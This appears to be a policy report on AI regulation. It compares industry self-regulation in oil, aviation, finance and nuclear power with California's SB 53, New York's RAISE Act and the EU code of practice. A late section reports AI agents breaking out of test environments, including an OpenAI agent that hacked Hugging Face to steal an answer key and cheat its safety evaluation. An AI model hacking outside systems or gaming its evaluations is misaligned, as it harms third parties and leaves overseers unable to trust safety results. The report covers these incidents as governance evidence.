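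Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, API's double role shows that it had a motive and an opportunity to weaken standards, and its resistance to rules shows that it acted on that motive elsewhere. Proving that API weakened standards would also require comparing particular standards with what safety required. The commission also did not show that a better standard would have prevented this blowout, since companies can ignore good standards.

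The commission recommended that the industry police itself in addition to government enforcement. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, had suggested a body modeled on INPO, alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO works only on nuclear safety, so it doesn't have to defend the industry's wider interests in Washington. But soon after the report came out, the campaign group Oil Change International complained in *Compromised API set for key safety role* that the industry still planned to give the new safety work to API.

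AI companies face the same choice. If a single association writes tests for dangerous capabilities and also lobbies against laws that would require testing, a strict test would give lawmakers an argument that the association's lobbyists would have to fight, even if its engineers are honest. A separate standards body doesn't remove the companies' influence, because their employees may still sit on its committees, but nobody there has to both write tests and lobby.

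### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Boeing case concerns who checks compliance with safety rules rather than who writes them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards for aircraft but lets approved manufacturers use their own employees to carry out tests and inspections. These employees work for the company but are supposed to act for the FAA.

Federal agencies have used private inspectors since the 1920s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The FAA expanded the system in 2005, partly on the advice of an industry committee, and Congress encouraged it to delegate more. The FAA said delegation let its own staff focus on the most critical safety questions. The agency did need help, since the FAA office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40 employees in 2021.

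In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to activate on a reading from a single sensor, and pilots were largely unaware that it existed.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of a congressional committee published House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found four instances in which Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA had failed to represent its interests:

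- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
- In 2013 one of these employees agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training.
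- In 2016 another employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the problems that later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.
- In 2017 and 2018 an employee knew that Boeing was delivering planes with a sensor warning that didn't work, and did nothing to inform the FAA.

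Pressure from the employer may explain some of this. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the employees who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor on some design questions, including lightning protection on a different plane.

The report blamed "regulatory capture". Staff of one political party wrote it, but Boeing's own emails and documents support many of its findings. In December 2020, the Republican majority staff of a Senate committee separately found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the plane could fly again. But flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated a lot of its work, so delegation is compatible with a good safety record,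 at least when the plane's maker has no serious problem to hide.

Congress passed a reform law in December 2020 but kept delegation. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA now has to approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it and provide safety advisers they can consult. The law prohibits supervisors from interfering with these employees' work and requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs. It also forbids the FAA to reward its staff for meeting certification deadlines, and bars FAA employees from supervising oversight of a company they worked for in the past year. Congress also repealed its 2018 instructions to speed up certification, which included making full use of delegation.

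The Boeing case shows a weakness in the argument for a statutory floor. A floor constrains a company only if someone reliable checks whether its products comply. If the company's own employees do the checking and withhold bad results, the floor has no practical effect. FAA rules did not require Boeing to share some of the information it withheld, including the simulator result. An AI law that lets developers test their own models should therefore require them to report alarming results, including those from early versions, and protect the employees who report them.

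### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

AI companies now often point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, as a model. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for frontier AI based on FINRA. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of US deployment. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI is now planned, so it matters which parts of FINRA's design make it work.

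FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. Expulsion is therefore a severe penalty, because an expelled firm can't go on serving the public, whereas a chemical company could have left its trade association and kept making chemicals.

FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from within it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA generally has to submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. FINRA inspects firms, and it can fine or suspend them and bar individuals from the industry. Those it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress created the basis for this system in 1938, four years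 after it created the SEC, so the industry's body had a government supervisor from the beginning.

This is the strongest design of the five on paper, but the main research on misconduct in the industry suggests that discipline is weaker than the design implies. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) collected the disciplinary records of all 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. The records came from BrokerCheck, a public database that FINRA runs.

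Seven percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15 percent. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once. An earlier version of *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. The median payment to customers was $40,000.

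Employers punished misconduct, but other firms partly undid the punishment by hiring the advisers who lost their jobs. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards, and 44 percent of these found another job in the industry within a year, as PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* also reported. Some firms had persistently high rates of misconduct but survived alongside firms with clean records. One likely reason is that many ordinary investors don't know they can look up an adviser's past. In slides about the study, Egan and colleagues call the pattern of repeat offending "not consistent with swift and harsh punishment".

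The findings count against FINRA because it could have barred more of these people, but they don't measure its performance directly. The figures on lost jobs reflect employers' decisions, not FINRA's penalties. Some records come from disputes that a firm settled with a customer, and ending someone's career over one settlement might be unfair. The study also doesn't compare these advisers with similar ones under a purely governmental regulator. The SEC supervised FINRA throughout, so it allowed any discipline that was too mild.

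To FINRA's credit, outsiders could find this problem because it publishes individual records in a public database. INPO's secrecy may make companies more candid, but it makes a similar study of nuclear plants impossible. An AI body would have to choose between these approaches for each kind of information. It could reasonably keep the details of a dangerous capability secret while publishing the names of developers that failed to fix a problem on time.

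An AI body would find it hard to copy several of FINRA's strengths. FINRA regulates thousands of firms, so it can lose one without much damage to its budget. If six frontier developers funded an AI body equally, each would supply a sixth of its income. Compulsory fees would reduce this problem, but the body might still hesitate to expel a company it depended on. A voluntary first phase would be riskier, because a developer that disliked its results could leave.

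Public seats on the board help less if the people in them also have ties to the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. It recommends that AI companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the work of defining what counts as safe. This would separate, at least financially, the two things that API combined.

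FINRA's job is also easier in one respect, because its examiners can check whether a broker lied to a customer or took money from an account. There is no such settled check for dangerous AI capabilities, so an AI body with FINRA's legal powers could still depend on developers for its tests, its staff and access to unreleased models. A legal guarantee of access would help it more than another public seat on the board.

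### What the better records had in common

INPO has the best claim to success. FINRA comes next, and the records of Responsible Care and the delegated certification of the 737 MAX are clearly worse than INPO's. Board composition can't explain this order, because nuclear executives fill INPO's entire board, just as chemical executives filled the board that ran Responsible Care.

INPO had a credible penalty behind it and Responsible Care did not, which explains more of the difference in their performance. King and Lenox drew the same contrast and suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a government agency, independent certifiers, or even journalists and campaigners with access to good data.

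It matters as much that inspectors are informed as that they are outsiders. The FAA had far more power over Boeing than INPO had over a nuclear plant, since it could have refused to let the 737 MAX fly, but it did not know about the simulator test. INPO's inspectors came from the industry, but most had no stake in hiding a particular plant's faults, and some worked for companies that an accident there would have hurt. The Boeing employees were checking the company that decided their pay and promotion. An inspector from the same industry who doesn't work for the company being inspected can therefore be more useful than an official who hears only what that company passes on.

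Unlike INPO, API and the chemical association also existed to protect their members from regulation. This may be why their standards left so much to the companies, though having less power over their members than INPO did would also explain it.

Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. INPO differed from Responsible Care in at least five ways: it had fewer members, less competition among them, shared liability, outside inspections and a strong regulator behind it. Any one of these could explain most of the gap in their results. The measures of success also differ, and a year without a meltdown is not comparable to a year without fraud.

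The choice of cases may also mislead. Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong, and INPO because people think it went right. An industry body that quietly did a decent job with no government threat behind it would attract less research and might never appear in this comparison. The evidence shows that a shared code and good intentions are not reliably enough. It is only suggestive about whether a body like INPO or FINRA would work for AI, where the companies compete hard and the inspectors would still be learning how to inspect.

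## What happens when the law adopts developers' own safety plans?

Lawmakers can also require a company to write its own safety plan and punish it for breaking that plan. California did this for frontier developers in 2025. A developer there can be fined for ignoring its published plan, but not for publishing a weak one. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

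### Regulating the planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name. Most safety rules either require particular equipment or methods, or set a result that companies must achieve, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based regulation instead requires a company to study its own risks, decide how to control them and check that the controls work.

American meat and poultry companies have worked under a rule of this kind since the late 1990s. A company has to list the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, and set its own limit for each point. Federal inspectors don't approve the plan in advance, but they can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A company that ships contaminated food has broken the rule even if its plan looked good.

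Coglianese and Lazer recommend the approach when two conditions hold. The first is that officials can't cheaply measure the result they care about, so they can't simply set a target. The second is that the companies differ from one another, or their technology changes quickly, so no single method would suit them all. Companies then know much more than the regulator, and the public may gain from letting them choose their own methods.

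AI safety meets both conditions fairly well. Nobody has a settled measure of how dangerous a model is, and a testing method that officials wrote into law this year could be useless next year. But the approach only works if companies take the public's goals seriously when they plan, and then do what they planned. If a regulator can't ensure both steps, Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to avoid carrying out costly plans. A regulator that can't measure danger will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

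Regulators rarely rely on plans alone. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a study of high-hazard industries such as offshore oil, found that regulators usually combine management rules with narrower rules about specific dangers. It also suggested collecting data on near misses, because disasters are too rare to show whether a rule is working. It noted a lack of systematic research on which kinds of rule work where.

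### What pollution planning achieved

The best study of this question is Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?* In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared changes at those that had to plan with changes at those that did not.

The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The extra reduction was about 30 percent. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes an early version of the study, which put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds. The effect faded and was no longer detectable about six years after a state adopted its law.

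This is much better evidence than we have for most forms of co-design, though the states were not a random sample and the plants reported their own releases. It is also slightly surprising, because Massachusetts, one of the 14 states, did not require companies to follow their plans or let the public read them, although a state-authorized planner had to certify each one.

Coglianese and Lazer offer a likely explanation. Some ways of using fewer chemicals also save money, but managers don't always think they are worth the time to look for. If a law forces managers to look, they will find some of these changes and make them without further pressure. This would also explain why the effect faded, because a factory runs out of cheap improvements. Participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning alone could lead companies to make large investments.

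The result therefore applies poorly to the most important AI safety measures. A developer that studies its models may find some cheap fixes, and it has commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. But holding back a finished model for two months of extra testing doesn't save the developer money. Unlike the Massachusetts law, a planning law for AI has to make developers follow their plans.

### From voluntary frameworks to SB 1047

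Frontier developers began writing safety plans before any law required them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will add if a model acquires them. Developers could rewrite their frameworks at any time.

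In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill, SB 1047, that went well beyond making these promises binding. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

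Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024, saying that it would support the bill if he amended it. The legislature made several of the changes in August:

- **Penalties before harm.** The attorney general could originally have sought penalties for unsafe practices before anything went wrong. The amended bill allowed penalties only after a model had caused harm or threatened it imminently, although the attorney general could still ask a court to order changes.
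- **A new agency.** The original bill created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. The amended bill dropped it and kept a board inside an existing agency.
- **The legal standard.** Developers would originally have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. The amended bill asked for "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law.

Changing the standard to reasonable care arguably made the bill more workable, because courts have long experience with that standard and nobody knew how to give assurance about a frontier model. The change to penalties seems to have weakened the bill. Anthropic thought that officials didn't yet know enough to judge safety practices in advance, and that the fear of paying for harm would motivate developers better. That reasoning is sensible for ordinary accidents, but a fine after a catastrophe comes too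 late to prevent it, and the developer may not be able to pay for the damage.

Anthropic's chief executive then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who ran the developer xAI, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection is reasonable, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. So either Newsom changed his mind or this objection didn't decide the veto. Neither possibility shows that the companies' lobbying caused it.

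### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to study the subject. Their June 2025 report discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report's approach, which his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

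The law's frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are "large" and have the following duties:

- **Write and follow a framework.** It has to describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review it every year.
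- **Publish.** The framework goes on the developer's website, with redactions for trade secrets and security. With each new model, the developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and the part that outsiders played in them.
- **Report.** The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the authorities within 24 hours. It also sends the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its own models internally.

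Smaller frontier developers publish a much shorter report but have the same duty to report incidents. The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A large developer that breaks these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

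According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer has to describe how it uses outside testers, for example, but could presumably write that it seldom uses them. In terms of the model of biased advice, California let the developers write the rule and set almost no minimum requirements for it. Meat companies also write their own plans, but they are subject to inspection, and contaminated meat is illegal regardless of what is in the plan.

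### What lawmakers cut

SB 53 was stricter until a few weeks before it passed. The Assembly committee lists the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm. The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers, and the state's technology department will instead send the legislature recommendations every year.

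The amendments also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation of law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that these late changes weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

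Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Most of the open opposition came from trade associations, which fits the division of labor that Tran and colleagues found in federal comments.

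This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture. The governor's own experts had said the public interest called for independent evaluation and a way to keep the law's scope up to date. The amendments moved away from that view on both points. A legislative committee recorded that the amendments answered the opposition's concerns. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

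A good counterargument is that Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener may have judged that he would veto another if it kept the audits. In that case, the choice was between a mild law and none. Even if this was capture, it was the weak kind, because the public is probably better off with SB 53 than without it.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology investors and trade groups fought it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended law.

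| Bill or law | Does it ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | No | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act after the amendments | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

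For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. New York kept one stricter rule, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also set up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The amendments weakened the rules but also made them more workable, because companies can more easily comply with two similar laws than with two different ones.

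### The first test of a published plan

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group said OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk and then released it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's own framework required.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model posed a high cybersecurity risk and could also work on its own for long periods, which its tests suggested this model could not do. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets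 is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law.

Because of the law, the Midas Project could point to a possible offense, whereas before 2026 a critic could only have complained that OpenAI had broken a promise. But OpenAI had written the text that a court would have to interpret, and the text's vagueness became part of the company's defense.

Holding developers legally to their own safety plans gives them an incentive to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of outside testing and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both stop after six weeks, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly hasn't, so a lawyer for either company would recommend the second wording.

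### Did developers weaken their plans?

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the law sets no standard for that justification.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on. The commitment had been the most demanding in any of the major frameworks, and Anthropic was the company most supportive of the state laws.

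Competition explains this change at least as well as the law does, so it would be a mistake to blame the law. OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, when it said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Frameworks can also get stricter. After its agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Still, SB 53 let a developer withdraw an important promise, provided it did so in public.

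### The hack that the law did not cover

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a letter to OpenAI from the attorneys general of Iowa and other states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), the agent was trying to steal an answer key to cheat on its safety evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI revealed the hack voluntarily.

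This is the kind of near miss that the National Academies would want a regulator to collect. The late amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The committee's summary doesn't specify which categories, so the earlier text might not have covered the hack either. Wiener told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

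OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company may have been sincere, though a large developer can also meet new duties more easily than its smaller rivals can. Either way, the request is evidence against the idea that the industry will always defend the legal text it obtained.

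Enforcement has been cautious. In late September, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The emergency office's first public summary of incidents, due by January 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out developers' names, so readers won't be able to tell which companies had the most incidents.

### Enforceable duties or the industry's own terms?

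Supporters can fairly say that these laws turned revocable promises into enforceable duties. A developer can no longer quietly ignore its framework, lie about following it, or decline to have one. These are real gains, and they require little of developers. The laws also give outsiders a text against which to check a company's behavior, as the Midas Project did within weeks.

Critics are partly right that the laws froze the industry's preferred content. The topics in SB 53 closely match what the leading developers were already publishing, and the laws leave out measures that most of those developers had resisted, such as compulsory audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models. But developers can still change the plans themselves, and it might have been better to freeze those too. A developer that had to keep its 2025 promises until a regulator released it from them would have a much firmer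 duty than one that can edit them and explain later.

So far, the laws regulate developers' honesty more than their safety. Honesty still matters because officials who can read every developer's framework and risk summaries will be better able to write real minimum safety standards later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Counting near misses as incidents and making developers wait a set period before a weaker framework takes effect would help a lot and require little new administration.

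The federal government may not give states time to strengthen their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make legislators more cautious about strengthening one. If a court struck down California's SB 53 or Congress overrode it, developers' safety frameworks would again be voluntary in the state, but developers that had signed the European code of practice would still have to answer to EU regulators.

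## Who shaped the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI?

California left developers to decide what their safety plans should contain. The EU instead asked 13 independent experts to write a detailed code of practice, consulted developers on it, and let each developer choose whether to sign. Large companies had better access to the experts than anyone else. They also got several changes they wanted, including the removal of discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The final code still requires outside testing of many models, which Google and Microsoft had opposed.

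### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold.

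The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, and the code supplies it. Developers can sign the code or show that they comply in another way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers that refuse to sign have more work to do because they must show that their own methods are good enough. Signing doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find a developer compliant. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

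The Act's duties are a statutory floor because the experts could not remove them. But a duty to assess "systemic risks" could cover two risks or twenty, so the code largely determines how demanding the duties are. The Act also contained a mild penalty default, which allowed the European Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025.

### How the experts wrote it

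The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, opened the process on September 30, 2024, with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. They came from AI companies, other businesses, universities, civil society and groups representing authors and publishers. They joined four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. One was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants sent 427 submissions before the drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

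The process took less than a year from July 30, 2024, when the AI Office invited people to take part. The negotiated US rules that Coglianese studied took an average of 835 days. The chairs had an advantage over an American committee because they didn't need everyone's consent. When two sides disagreed, the chairs could listen to both and then choose a text.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies these workshops by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code. This is a reasonable argument for consulting them closely, because the chairs needed to know which tests were feasible. But a workshop for developers alone leaves out experts with the opposite bias, whose advice adds the most in Krishna and Morgan's model.

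### The investigation into access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting of the code. It drew on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft, and concluded that large technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the code.

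The groups found that 15 US companies, nearly half of those on a reported invitation list, could attend the developers' workshops. About 350 other organizations were excluded from the workshops but could join the working group meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, though they could react with emojis. Sources also told the investigators that the AI Office never sent participants the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite promising to.

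Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. A group in that position could object to a change developers had won but had little chance of reversing it.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. This was true, but the number of participants is a poor measure of influence. Someone who can explain a problem to the chairs for half an hour is more likely to persuade them than someone who gets one vote on a list of questions.

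The two groups campaign against corporate influence, and many of their sources were anonymous, so we should treat their conclusion that the code was weakened with some caution. Their central claim, about access, is much better supported, because the Commission's web page describes the separate workshops. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a Commission spokesperson denied that the process had favored anyone and said that everyone could take part on equal terms, but this is hard to reconcile with the web page.

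Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defense of the Commission, telling the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society, and the process was unusually open compared with an ordinary private consultation between a regulator and companies.

The drafting process may have become less open near the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed that the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, so he may have known people involved, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim.

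### The complaint about the consultants

The Commission had also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the AI Office during the drafting. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), the two campaign groups announced in May 2025 a complaint about the contract to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies.

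Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Microsoft gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The investigation also noted that the think tank's paying members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission's tender had ruled out contractors whose conflicting interests might harm their work.

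None of this shows that the consultants changed the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, although he considered them politically problematic. The consultants organized meetings and collected questions, and insiders said they also reviewed or summarized written submissions. This last task matters most because thirteen part-time chairs would struggle to read 354 submissions closely, so the people who summarize them can affect which arguments the chairs notice, even without meaning to.

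The Ombudsman can criticize the Commission but can't cancel a contract or rewrite the code. The complaint could therefore have more effect on how the Commission hires future consultants than on the code these consultants worked on.

### The complaint that the code went too far

Companies made the opposite accusation. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In February 2025, five months before the text was final, it announced that it would not sign. Twelve European technology associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, reportedly calling it too burdensome and asking for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

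Part of the companies' case was the legal argument that a code meant to explain the Act's duties should not add new ones. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper on the second draft, Google complained that the chairs were reviving ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". If that was accurate, it was a strong objection, because unelected chairs would have been adding to duties set by elected lawmakers.

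The companies could also threaten not to sign. A refusal would embarrass the Commission, which wanted the code to look like a success, though the company would still be bound by the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that signatures had become the measure of success, which let companies weaken the text by threatening to refuse. A civil society representative told the investigators that without signatures the code would be "a joke", so officials wanted to concede just enough to get them.

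Each large developer had its own leverage over the EU code because signing was voluntary and it could refuse. A California company can't choose whether SB 53 applies to it, so it has to persuade legislators or the governor.

### Which risks must developers assess?

Following two important provisions through all four versions is a better way to judge who influenced the text than relying on complaints from both sides, which are weak evidence.

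| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing of models with systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research moved under loss of human oversight | Required if the model may add to existing risks or the developer lacks expertise, and if it can find a qualified evaluator |
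| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to the optional list | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Required unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed "large-scale illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to broaden this by dropping "large-scale", because discrimination against a small minority might not qualify, and "illegal", because it was unclear how existing law applied to AI. The chairs kept both words in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and added notes excluding lawful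 free expression and intentional misuse.

According to the papers that the campaign groups saw, Google and Microsoft then used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made this change.

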